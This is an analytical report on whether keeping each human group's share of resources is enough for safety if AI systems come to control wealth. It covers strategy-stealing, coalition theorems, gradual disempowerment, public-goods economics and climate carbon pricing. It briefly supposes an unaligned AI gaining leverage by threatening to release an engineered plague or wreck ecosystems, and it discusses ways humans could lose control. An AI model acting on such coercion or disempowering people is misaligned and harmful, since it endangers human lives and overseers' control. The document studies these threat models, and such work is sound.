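# Shared goods that a share of resources cannot secure

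## The claim that keeping a share of resources is enough

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think people can accept that AI systems may come to control wealth and use it for purposes no person chose, so long as each human group keeps its current fraction of the world's wealth, computing power and other means of action. This report calls that fraction the group's resource share, and the view share preservation. A group with a tenth of the world's resources can buy roughly a tenth of its land, steel or computer chips, but it cannot buy a tenth of a stable climate, of a public debate in which people can still find out what is true, or of a biosphere free of engineered plagues. Goods like these exist at one level for everyone, and that level depends on what everyone does. A group could therefore keep its whole share while the things it most depends on get worse.

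### Christiano's argument

The reasoning behind share preservation owes much to *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 blog post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The post imagines a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that, as civilisation spreads to other stars, at least 99 percent of the universe's resources will go, in expectation, to things humans like. This hope rests on treating humans as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99 of 100 equal portions.

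The argument depends on the words "as good as", which rest on the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. People need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants the universe full of paperclips has nothing left to decide. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by playing what the opponent could have played. In Christiano's plainest illustration, an aligned AI makes money exactly as the unaligned one does, but the money goes into a different bank account.

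Christiano focuses on influence because, he argues, the long-term outcome depends on how much weight different preferences have and which outcomes are possible. He thinks present decisions barely affect which outcomes are possible, since that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but the gain is small because astronomical change takes billions of years and human choices shift the timetable by only decades. On this view, people mainly affect the relative weight of different preferences. That weight depends on wealth and power, so a group that keeps its share of both keeps its influence.

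He adds an exception in brackets, which is that decisions can also matter by causing extinction. Survival is a good that exists at a single level for everyone, so even the argument for counting shares depends on a shared good. How many other exceptions it needs depends on the time scale. To someone who cares about the next billion years, a ruined climate that people survive is a temporary setback, because the resources of space will still be available afterwards. Anyone who cares about the next two centuries will want a much longer list of exceptions, and most of the people whose safety is in question will live in that period.

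Christiano calls strategy-stealing a plausible default, but he writes that there is no clean argument for it and spends most of the post on ways it could fail. The failure he considers most important is that people learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. Some of the others involve shared goods. An AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. People who need those ecosystems cannot copy the threat, though machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. Humans could also lose influence by spending less on it. If an AI with 1 percent of resources puts everything into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with 10 percent of the influence. He regards that as a one-time loss, which a majority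 might recover by taxing savers.

In comments on the post, Rohin Shah thought it likely that humans who hold 99 percent of resources, have solved alignment and are not fighting each other would keep their 99 percent, but he was unsure how the world would get into that position. Wei Dai pointed out that people, himself included, use the same name for two different claims. The narrow claim is that humans can match the AI's gains in flexible influence. The wider claim adds that, given the universe and human values as they are, matching those gains leads to an acceptable outcome. Share preservation needs the wider claim. The objection from shared goods is consistent with the narrow claim, because a group may match every gain the AI makes and still be unable to get what it needs through influence over its own share.

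### What a coalition can guarantee

Christiano credits the symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor, whose *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* puts it in mathematical form. The mathematics shows which step fails when the argument is applied to a shared good such as the climate.

In a unit-sum game, n players divide a fixed prize of size 1. Each player picks an action, and these actions, possibly along with some unknown fact about the world, determine each player's share. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions they swap shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. Players may form coalitions and choose their actions jointly, at random if they like. To apply this to AI, let each player stand for an equal slice of the world's resources and let the prize be influence over the future. A coalition's fraction of the players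 is then its share of resources.

Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns large coalitions. Take any whole number k greater than 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, and the policies of the other players are given, then it has a policy that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. (A policy is a set of probabilities for the possible actions, so the coalition has to know how the others roll their dice but not how the dice land.)

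Suppose 90 of 100 players form a coalition, so k is 10, and split into nine teams of ten. Each team draws its actions independently, with the same probabilities that the ten outsiders use. By symmetry, the nine teams and the outsiders all expect the same share, which is a tenth because the shares add up to 1. The coalition therefore expects nine tenths. The general proof works the same way. The coalition forms k − 1 teams the size of the outside group, and any players left over can act however they like. These teams and the outsiders make k groups with equal expected shares. The shares total at most 1, so the outsiders expect at most 1/k. Since the whole prize is always divided among the players, the coalition expects at least 1 − 1/k. When k is 100, this gives Christiano's 99 to 1.

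The guarantee rises in steps (a half, two thirds, three quarters and so on), and a coalition between two steps can count only on the lower one. A small game shows this limit. Five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the prize. Two players team up, one choosing red and the other blue. If the remaining three all choose the same colour, the pair has the only winner and takes the whole prize. If the three divide two against one, the pair and the three have one winner each and split the prize equally. So the three can never get more than half the prize, even though they hold 60 percent of the places.

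Small coalitions do far worse, as Taylor's Theorem 1 shows. For any fraction, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any majority coalition can take all but that fraction of the prize. The proof uses a guessing game in which every player picks a number from 1 to k, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. A majority can agree on a random number and all pick it, so its number always wins. An outsider gets a share only by picking the same number, which happens one time in k. The outsiders together therefore expect at most 1/k of the prize, and k can be as large as one likes. If k is 1,000, ten outsiders in a game of 100 players expect about one ten-thousandth of the prize.

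A group with a tenth of the resources is therefore not guaranteed a tenth of even a good that can be divided. Theorem 2 protects the human total against a small AI minority, but it doesn't protect one human group against everyone else, and share preservation is a view about each group. The difference is easy to miss because all 99 human groups happen to do equally well in Christiano's example.

Neither theorem applies cleanly to the real world. The majority in the guessing game has to keep its number secret, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so the minority's near-total loss is possible but should not be taken as a forecast. Theorem 2 avoids this problem because each team needs no more internal coordination than the outsiders have. However, it relies on copying plans for gaining resources, and which plans work depends on a group's circumstances.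 For example, a group without a coastline cannot copy a plan for running a port.

### Goods without a fixed total

Economists call a good excludable if someone can, at reasonable cost, stop people who haven't paid from using it. A cinema is excludable because staff can check tickets at the door. Light from a street lamp is non-excludable because it falls on everyone who walks past. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. A radio broadcast is non-rival because even a million listeners do not use it up. A good can have one property without the other. A half-empty cinema is excludable but barely rival, while fish in the open sea are rival but very hard to fence off. A public good is both non-excludable and non-rival. Street lighting is the usual small example, and a stable climate is a very large one. A place at a state school is not a public good in this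 sense, whoever pays for it, because the school can turn a child away.

A public good does not fit Taylor's model, because it has no fixed total for the players to divide. If the level of the good is G, each of n groups enjoys G, and the sum of what they receive is nG, which changes with what the groups do. Most of the proof of Theorem 2 still works. A majority can still split into teams, copy the outsiders and, by symmetry, end up equal with them. The last step, in which the majority collects whatever the minority did not get, fails because it requires a fixed total. Copying therefore makes the groups equal but does not determine whether the level of the good is high or low.

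Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and one finds it can grow richer by running dirty power stations. The other nine copy the strategy. Everyone's wealth rises by the same amount, and each group keeps exactly one tenth of the resources. Strategy-stealing has succeeded completely, but the air now holds smoke from all ten groups' power stations.

People can read the claim that a group "cannot secure a tenth of a stable climate" in three ways, and some of these readings pose a much bigger problem for share preservation than others.

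The claim that a share of resources cannot secure some shared goods may mean only that those goods cannot be divided. Nobody can have a tenth of a stable climate, for example. This is true, but it does not make anyone worse off, just as nobody is worse off because the eradication of smallpox cannot be divided.

Or it may mean that the group gets the same level of the good as everyone else, whatever its size. This often favors small groups. A country with a thousandth of the world's resources is as free of smallpox as any other, which is a thousand times what it would get if that good were divided in proportion to resources. The same level need not bring the same benefit, since a given sea level affects an atoll and a mountain differently. Read this way, the sentence is closer to an argument for not worrying about shares at all.

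The troubling sense of "cannot secure" is that the group cannot set the level of the good. A group secures a good, in the sense that matters for safety, if it can bring the good about or keep it by its own means, whatever others do. A group that has the good only because others supply it has not secured it, even if it notices no difference while the supply lasts. With a tenth of the resources, a group can affect the climate a little, but the outcome still depends on others. A group with nine tenths may be no better off if the last tenth is enough to wreck the good. Whether it is enough depends on how separate contributions combine, which varies from one good to another.

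A defender of share preservation can fairly reply that hardly anything passes so strict a test. A group with a tenth of the world's land keeps it only while the neighbours respect the title deeds, and Theorem 1 has already shown a minority losing nearly all of a divisible prize. The objection is therefore one of degree, but the difference is considerable. A group needs others to stay off its land, and it can put some of its own resources into fences and guards. These cannot protect its climate, which depends on others giving up profitable things that they do on their own land with their own money.

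Lukas Finnveden had already connected strategy-stealing to public goods in a comment on Christiano's post. He sorted the possible failures into types and noted that Taylor's argument requires zero-sum games, which real life does not supply. (Unit-sum and zero-sum games are equivalent here, because subtracting 1/n from every player's share makes the total zero.) Among the failures he listed was "Smaller groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods". His example of such a good is not raising the probability of extinction. Small groups benefit equally from what large groups contribute, so they may end up with a disproportionate fraction of resources by free riding, which means leaving others to contribute. Finnveden's concern is that shares will shift towards whoever contributes least, whereas the objection about the tenth would apply even if shares stayed the same.

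Other things are public goods only because people care about them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. If people care somewhat about such things but more about their own private pleasures, each will spend on the private pleasures, even though all of them would be better off if they all spent on the moral public good instead. As with a failing climate, this loss can occur without changing anyone's share of resources, but it is milder because people miss out on an improvement rather than becoming worse off.

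In a talk on whether good values can compete in a world where AI has made human labour obsolete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates failures of strategy-stealing from negative-sum dynamics, in which competition shrinks the total, as in the case of the dirty power stations. He regards the failures of strategy-stealing as the deeper threat, because they could put good values at a lasting disadvantage against values that aim only at growth and power. That judgement is about the very long run, and it is no reason to think that a group with a steady share is safe in the meantime.

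### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has made the question more pressing by arguing that humans could lose control without any AI rebellion. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, it argues, partly because people steer them through votes and consumer choices. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the larger reason is that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas need people to hold them. If AI does all this work more cheaply, these systems will no longer depend on people and will lose the pressure to serve them that came from that dependence. Trouble in one system also spreads to others, as when companies use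 new economic power to shape the rules. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of economic influence shrinks. For culture, the paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who remain marginal in the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop maintaining the supply chains that human life requires because humans no longer have enough money to make it profitable.

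Preserving people's share of resources would prevent much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, at least in the economy, since people who still hold most of the world's purchasing power remain customers whom somebody will want to serve. It is less clear what it would do for politics and culture. For example, a group with a tenth of the resources cannot buy a tenth of a government that answers to its citizens.

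Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose relative standing while their absolute condition holds up or improves. In their harsher economic scenarios, the relative loss causes an absolute one, as people with a shrinking share of the money get priced out. Damage to shared goods can cause an absolute loss without a relative one. Ten groups could each keep exactly a tenth of everything that can be owned, so that none is disempowered relative to the others, and together still make the planet a place where none of them can grow food.

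## How a shared good depends on what each group does

Ten groups with equal shares could still look after a shared good between them, provided each paid enough. The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much is enough in 1954, in an article of just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2006). A bakery should bake another loaf if some customer values it at more than it costs, because only one customer will eat it. One more unit of a shared good benefits everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Supply is efficient when that sum, for the last unit, equals the unit's cost. (Efficient means that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.)

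Nobody acting alone has a reason to add up other people's benefits. A government could try, but it would have to ask people what the good is worth to them. Samuelson saw that people would have a selfish reason to answer falsely if their taxes depended on their answers.

### A worked example

Let G be the supply of a shared good, and let each unit cost 1. The total benefit, in the same units as the cost, is 100 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the supply therefore adds the same benefit, about 69. One more unit adds roughly 100/G, so each unit adds less than the one before. At a supply of 50, another unit adds a benefit of about 2 and costs 1. At 100, its benefit equals its cost, so 100 is the efficient supply.

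The supply G is the same for every group, but a group with share s of the resources receives share s of the benefit, assuming that those who own more have more to lose. A group with a tenth of the resources therefore gets a benefit of 10 ln G, and one more unit is worth 10/G to it. It stops paying when the supply reaches 10. The other nine groups stop there too, because no group gains by paying for an eleventh unit, whoever supplied the first ten. The ten groups therefore supply 10 units in total.

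If the ten groups contribute equally to this small supply, each contributes 1, receives 23 and nets about 22. If each had contributed 10, the supply would have been 100 and each would have netted about 36. Each group holds a tenth of the resources in both cases, so their shares don't explain the loss.

An agreement to contribute 10 each would fix the problem if it held. But if nine groups kept to it and the tenth dropped out, the supply would fall only from 100 to 90. The tenth group would lose about 1 in benefit and save 10, so it would net 45 rather than 36. This is free riding, and every group has the same incentive to do it.

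A hundred equal groups together own the same resources as the ten did, but the supply stops at 1. In general, with n equal groups it stops at 100/n. Mancur Olson made this the theme of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that the more parties share a benefit, the less of it goes to whoever contributes. Share preservation requires that people keep their resources, but the supply also depends on how many groups those resources are divided among.

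Olson saw an advantage in inequality for the same reason. *Wealth inequality and collective action* (Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov, 2007) summarises his argument that a member with a big enough stake may gain from providing the good even if it pays the entire cost. Suppose one group holds 30 percent and seven others hold 10 percent each. The large group pays until the supply reaches 30. The others would have stopped at 10, so they pay nothing. Compared with full cooperation, each small group nets almost as much, at 34, but the large group nets 72 instead of 108.

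In experiments, people split the cost more evenly than the theory predicts. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) gave students a two-person game with the same kind of benefit curve. Units cost 10 cents, and one player had reason to bring the total up to 9, the other up to 8. In theory the first should buy all nine and the second none, though a total of 17 would be efficient. Over 14 rounds with changing partners, pairs who chose at the same time bought 8.55 units on average, close to the predicted total, but the two players paid about equally. Sharing equally cost them little, since each unit was only 10 cents. An experiment by Gächter (2009) also found a more even split than predicted, and attributed it to people's readiness to punish a partner who moved first and gave nothing.

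Paying also lowers the payer's share. Suppose ten groups own 100 each, and one pays 10 for the shared good while the rest pay nothing. That group now owns 90 out of 990, so its share has dropped from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. Even if the benefit came as money, each group would receive it in proportion to what it owned, so the payer's share would not recover. A group that judges its safety by its share therefore has a further reason not to pay. An agreement under which every group pays in proportion to what it owns avoids this problem because it leaves all shares unchanged.

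The effect can be large over time. Suppose the group with 30 percent has a wealth of 300, its seven neighbours have 100 each, and the good has to be bought again every year while nothing else changes. After about ten years of paying alone, the large group is no richer than its neighbours, and the supply has fallen from 30 to about 12. Lukas Finnveden worried that free riders would gradually gain on everyone else, and here they do. But they are harmed too, because they no longer have a rich neighbour to buy as much of the good.

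### Moving wealth from one group to another

Moving wealth around may not raise the supply of a shared good, even if supply depends on who is rich. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed that a small transfer among people who already contribute leaves the supply unchanged.

Cornes and Hartley (2006) give a short proof in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*. In their model, each group divides its wealth between private spending and the shared good, the supply is the sum of the contributions, and richer groups want more of both. For any given level of the shared good, a contributing group's tastes determine how much it spends privately, and the rest of its wealth goes into the good. If the group receives 10 from another contributing group and the level stays the same, it contributes all 10, and the other group contributes 10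 less. The two changes cancel out, so the level does stay the same.

Suppose two groups own 60 each, and each likes its private spending to match the level of the shared good. Each spends 40 privately and contributes 20, so the level is 40. If 10 moves from one group to the other, the poorer group, with 50, contributes 10, and the richer one, with 70, contributes 30. The level is still 40, and both still spend 40 on themselves. The richer group has 58 percent of the wealth but is no better off than the other, because it contributes all its extra wealth to the shared good, which both enjoy.

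This stops once the poorer group has no contribution left to withdraw. If 30 has moved to the richer group, the poorer group keeps all of its remaining 30 for private use, the richer one splits its 90 in half, and the level of the shared good rises to 45. Bardhan and colleagues list the other conditions. One group's contribution must be a perfect substitute for another's, and contributors must get nothing from their payment except the shared good.

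Tastes must also stay fixed when wealth moves. In the example with 100 ln G they change, because a group's stake grows with what it owns. That is why a single group with 30 percent could raise the supply from 10 to 30. If each of the ten groups had kept a stake of 10 ln G regardless of its wealth, the supply would have stayed at 10. Either assumption can be reasonable. A group's stake in preventing floods may grow with its wealth because it has more property to lose, but its stake in preventing a plague may not, since plague kills the poor at least as readily as the rich.

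The neutrality result is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast. The model implies that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the population grows. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) pointed out that real charitable giving is very different, and concluded that people must also give for reasons outside the model.

Field evidence on inequality also supports Olson less than the arithmetic suggests. Most of the studies that Bardhan and colleagues review find less cooperation where wealth is more unequal. In India and Mexico, for instance, groups of farmers with more unequal landholdings maintained their shared irrigation channels less well, although research in South Indian villages found rich farmers taking the lead. In Bardhan and colleagues' own model, farmers need both land and water, and each extra unit of land adds less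 to a farmer's output. Output net of effort is then highest when all farmers who contribute to the water supply have the same amount of land, and all who don't contribute have the same amount as each other, but the amounts differ between the two groups.

### Four ways for contributions to combine

So far, the level of the good has been the sum of what the groups contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this sum rule with two others, the weakest link and the best shot. Economists have also studied goods that appear only once contributions pass a threshold. A group with a tenth of the resources can achieve different things under each of these four rules.

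Under the sum rule, a group with a tenth of the resources can neither supply the good alone nor spoil it. Alone, it will supply at most 10 units, when the efficient supply is 100. If it contributes nothing while the others cooperate, the supply drops to 90 and each of them loses about 1, so serious harm requires many groups to refuse. However, this assumes that contributing nothing is the worst a group can do. If destroying a unit takes only a tenth of the resources needed to supply one, a single group can destroy all 100 units with the 10 it would otherwise have contributed.

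Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the level of the good equals the smallest contribution. Suppose ten equal groups each hold a tenth of the coast, and raising the whole ring by one unit costs 1, or 0.1 per group. Each group wants the dyke to reach 100, which is the efficient height. No group can free ride, because no other group will build its stretch. Hirshleifer therefore expected less undersupply under this rule than under the sum rule.

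Groups must trust one another, because a group that expects a neighbour to stop at 5 has no reason to build above 5. Cornes and Hartley show that any common level up to the one the least willing group would choose is stable, though all the groups would be better off at the highest of these levels. A group with a tenth of the resources can therefore spoil a weakest-link good, even though it cannot supply one on its own.

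Shares of resources matter here in a way they do not under the sum rule. A group with a tenth of the coast but only 5 percent of the resources would build its dyke only to 50, and its neighbours would get no more protection than that however high they built their own. Preserving shares can help in such a case, because a group that becomes too poor to maintain its stretch endangers everyone, but the neighbours could also pay for its dyke.

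Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If ten groups each try to develop a vaccine and everybody uses the best one, the other nine efforts add nothing. A group with a tenth of the resources can supply a good like this, up to a point. If one group contributes 10 units, every group gets a benefit of 23, which leaves the contributor with a net gain of 13. A group cannot spoil the good by holding back, because any other group can contribute instead, but each would prefer that another group did. No single group will contribute 100 units, because it would give up 100 to gain only 46.

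A dam is useless until it reaches across the valley. Suppose it costs 100 and, once finished, is worth 46 to each of ten groups. If the other nine have put in 90, the last group would save 10 by refusing to pay but lose 46, so it pays. If it expects the others to put in only 40, it keeps its money. One group could profitably build the dam alone only if the cost were below 46. By refusing to pay, it can stop the project if the others have no time or money to spare, but otherwise they can cover the missing 10 for about 1.1 each.

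All this depends on the groups knowing where the threshold is. When none of them knows, a contribution makes success only slightly more likely, so a group can again gain by free riding.

### Laboratory tests of the rules

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had pairs of players contribute under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. In one version, one player moved first and the other responded, while in a harder version both made sealed choices at the same time. When players took turns, they behaved much as theory predicts, free riding least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. With sealed choices, they came partway to the theoretical ideal.

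Andreoni and colleagues later tested the best-shot case, with 42 students in each of three games. Theory predicts that the first mover contributes nothing and the second buys 8 units, so the first earns $1.14 and the second $0.35. In the last five rounds, 61 percent of best-shot pairs reached exactly that outcome. Theory predicts the same lopsided outcome when players take turns under the sum rule, but only 17 percent of pairs reached it. Andreoni and colleagues think that people resist an unequal outcome if a fairer one would also leave the disadvantaged player better off. Splitting the cost does that under the sum rule. Under the best-shot rule, a second contribution is mostly wasted, so one player is left to pay the whole cost.

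Experiments with pairs understate how hard it is to provide a weakest-link good. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt note that two-player games supported Hirshleifer's optimism, but larger groups tend to slide towards the lowest contribution. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested groups of ten, with 580 students in Vienna. Each player had 20 tokens. The first ten cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the rest cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

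Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to reach a threshold of 15 tokens. Under the sum rule, the group needed 150 in total. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only that it lay in a narrow range (14 to 16 tokens each, or 140 to 160 in total) or a wide one (10 to 20 each, or 100 to 200 in total). Everyone played once without communicating, then again in a reshuffled group after seeing one another's non-binding pledges and proposals. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold in the second round.

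| What players knew about the threshold | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 90% | 60% |
| A narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| A wide range | 15% | 50% |

Under the weakest-link rule, a known threshold gave players an obvious number to agree on, and 99 percent of them contributed at least 15 tokens. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, average contributions hardly changed, but 5 percent of players gave nothing. In randomly formed groups of ten, that rate would put at least one such player in about 40 percent of groups. Four in ten groups were indeed certain to fail because someone had given less than the lowest possible threshold. Generous players could have made up the difference under the sum rule, but not under the weakest-link rule.

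Talking helped under both rules. Without pledges, only 30 percent of groups reached a known threshold under either rule. When the threshold was uncertain over a wide range, the chance of reaching it was 2 percent under the weakest-link rule and 37 percent under the sum rule.

The finding that uncertainty does little harm under the sum rule is open to doubt. In the earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on which Carlsson and colleagues modeled theirs, uncertainty cut success from 80 percent to 7 percent. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that uncertainty generally did harm, most of all when players did not know the odds. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that trust explains the difference. Their players largely kept their pledges, while players in one of the earlier experiments pledged similar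 amounts but gave only about half of what they had pledged. Those earlier players had five practice rounds, which may have taught them how far to trust a pledge. Countries and companies have had much longer to watch one another break promises, so the results showing more harm are probably a better guide to how they would behave. The Vienna players also had equal means and equal stakes, unlike real groups.

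Shutting out free riders can work better than promises. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) put students in teams of four whose output depended on the average, the smallest or the largest contribution. In some teams, whoever gave least got nothing from the common project. Contributions in those teams rose almost at once to the maximum under the average and largest-contribution rules. Under the smallest-contribution rule, they rose much only if the other members also received the excluded player's portion. Nobody can shut a free rider out of a stable climate, so groups that depend on one need another way to make free riding expensive, such as a price on carbon emissions.

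## A stable climate

Carbon dioxide (CO2) spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from one in Hunan. That makes the climate the clearest large-scale example of the sum rule. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, finds that the warming CO2 causes is nearly proportional to the total people have emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Because warming depends on the running total, cutting emissions slows it, but the temperature settles only once people add no more CO2 than they remove.

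### What one group gains by stopping

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the year's CO2 emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes. Of that, 38.2 billion comes from fossil fuels and cement, and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation. A group responsible for a tenth of the total emits 4.3 billion tonnes a year. If it emitted nothing for the next 25 years, it would keep about 108 billion tonnes out of the air and avoid 0.05°C of warming (0.03 to 0.07°C across the IPCC's range). If everyone else kept emitting at today's rate, the world would warm by 0.44°C over those years instead of 0.49°C.

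The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C. At the present rate, that will take about three and a half years. If the group stopped emitting completely, it would take four or five months longer. Even China, which produces 32 percent of fossil emissions, would avoid only about 0.14°C of warming in 25 years by ending all of its fossil emissions.

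These calculations overstate the effect of one group giving up coal and oil. When it does, fuel gets cheaper for others, who burn more of it, and some of the group's factories may move abroad. Economists call this leakage.

The same arithmetic limits the harm one group can do, but only at today's scale. If a group that produces a tenth of the world's emissions doubled them, it would add 0.05°C of warming in 25 years. If AI made the world economy ten times larger and no cleaner, a group with the same one-tenth share would emit 43 billion tonnes a year, as much as the whole world does now.

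Removing CO2 from the air cannot yet solve this problem. Excluding conventional methods such as tree planting, removal each year offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, or roughly 2 million tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project. One group would have to remove 39 billion tonnes a year to cancel the other nine groups' emissions, which is many thousands of times the amount these methods remove now. Faster growth may eventually make removal on that scale affordable.

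A group can do more by changing what others want to buy. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports research finding that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Half of the emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China. Once somebody has made solar panels cheap, others buy them to save money, whether or not they care about the climate. Cheap clean technology is closer to a best-shot good than to one that depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, and a group with a tenth of the resources could plausibly supply some of it.

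So far this has slowed the growth of emissions but not reversed it. Total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before, and 2026 will probably set a record. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent, though Carbon Brief gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Part of the expected fall comes from the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use, and that effect is unlikely to last.

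### The price a group puts on its own emissions

The social cost of carbon, γ, is the money value of the harm that one more tonne of CO2 does to everyone, now and later. A group that suffers a share θ of the world's damage loses θγ from each tonne. If it cares only about itself, it will cut its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost θγ. A tax of θγ per tonne would have the same effect, so θγ is the group's self-interested carbon price.

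Suppose each tonne of emissions does γ = $25 of harm and the group suffers a tenth of it. The group charges its own people only $2.50 a tonne, because the other $22.50 of harm falls on other groups. A factory that could avoid a tonne for $3 therefore goes on emitting. If ten equal groups all reason this way, each charges a tenth of the efficient price.

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) derives the same rule for countries, assuming that a country's share of damage matches its share of world output. Each country's carbon price is then its share times the efficient price, and the average price, weighted by country size, is the efficient price times the sum of the squared shares. This sum is the Herfindahl index, better known as a measure of how far a few firms dominate an industry. In Nordhaus's example of ten equal countries, the index is 10 percent, so the carbon price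 and the cut in emissions are both 10 percent of their efficient levels. With countries' actual outputs the index is about 12 percent, and a more detailed model of 12 regions gives a price 11 percent of the efficient one.

A hundred equal groups would reach only 1 percent of the efficient price, while one group with 30 percent and seven with 10 percent each would reach 16 percent.

Free riding is less severe here than when a small group pays nothing once a large one has bought enough. Every group can cut some emissions at almost no cost, and it does so whatever the others do. According to Kotchen's *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2016), efficiency requires the last tonne avoided to cost the same in every country, and that cost to equal the harm a tonne does worldwide. A self-interested country stops cutting once avoiding another tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne would do at home.

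Doing the cheapest cuts first also means that making a tenth of the cuts brings more than a tenth of the net gain. If the cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut, as Nordhaus assumes, ten equal groups acting alone get 19 percent of the net gain they would get by acting together. His full model gives a similar figure. When γ is $50, uncoordinated action is worth $63 billion a year, about 20 percent of the $312 billion that the best agreements are worth.

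The assumption that damage is proportional to output is less well supported. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, estimate the harm country by country, adding up effects on farming, health, water, coasts and other areas. In their reference case, one more tonne costs China $3.90, Russia $1.80 and the United States $1.20, and the total for 198 countries is $8.40. The United States bears about a seventh of the net harm but has about a quarter of the world economy. India's figure is negative because, in the model, the benefit of extra CO2 to its crops outweighs the harm from warming. Northern Europe and Greenland also gain, partly from lower heating bills. A purely self-interested government in any of these places would have no reason to charge for carbon.

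Those dollar amounts are unreliable because they depend heavily on assumptions. When Hwang and Tol replace their sector-by-sector estimates with other published damage formulas, the world total ranges from $1.10 to $189.20. Valuing the future more highly raises the figures to $9.70 for China and $3.80 for the United States. The finding about ten equal groups is much more reliable, since a tenth of the damage gives a tenth of the efficient price whatever the total is.

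This argument depends on each extra tonne of emissions doing the same harm as the last. The IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes, such as much faster melting in Antarctica or forests dying back, and considers them more likely at higher temperatures. But nobody knows at what temperature they would start, so the temptation to leave the effort to others remains.

### When a group would charge the full price

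Kotchen shows that a country can still gain by charging the global cost when its choice affects what others choose, or when countries meet repeatedly and can reward or punish one another later. The simplest case is full matching, where each of the nine other groups cuts a tonne whenever the first one does. Each tonne the first group cuts then lowers total emissions by ten, and its benefit per tonne cut rises from γ/10 to γ.

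Agreeing on the price is a separate problem. Suppose all countries are going to charge one common carbon price and each can say what it should be. If the cost of cutting each further tonne rises steadily, a country's preferred price is the true social cost of carbon, γ, times its share of the damage divided by its share of the cost of cutting. A country with 10 percent of the damage and 5 percent of the cost would want a price of twice γ, because others pay for most of its protection. With 20 percent of the cost, it would want half of γ. Kotchen calls this preferred price a country's strategic social cost of carbon. It is always higher than what the country would charge alone, so there is room for a deal, but countries would still disagree about the common price even if they estimated γ honestly.

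Some countries could also lose from an efficient deal. Kotchen gives an example of two countries whose combined payoff is highest if both price emissions at their global cost, but one country is better off if neither does. The other country would have to compensate it.

### Why agreements fall apart, and the case for tariffs

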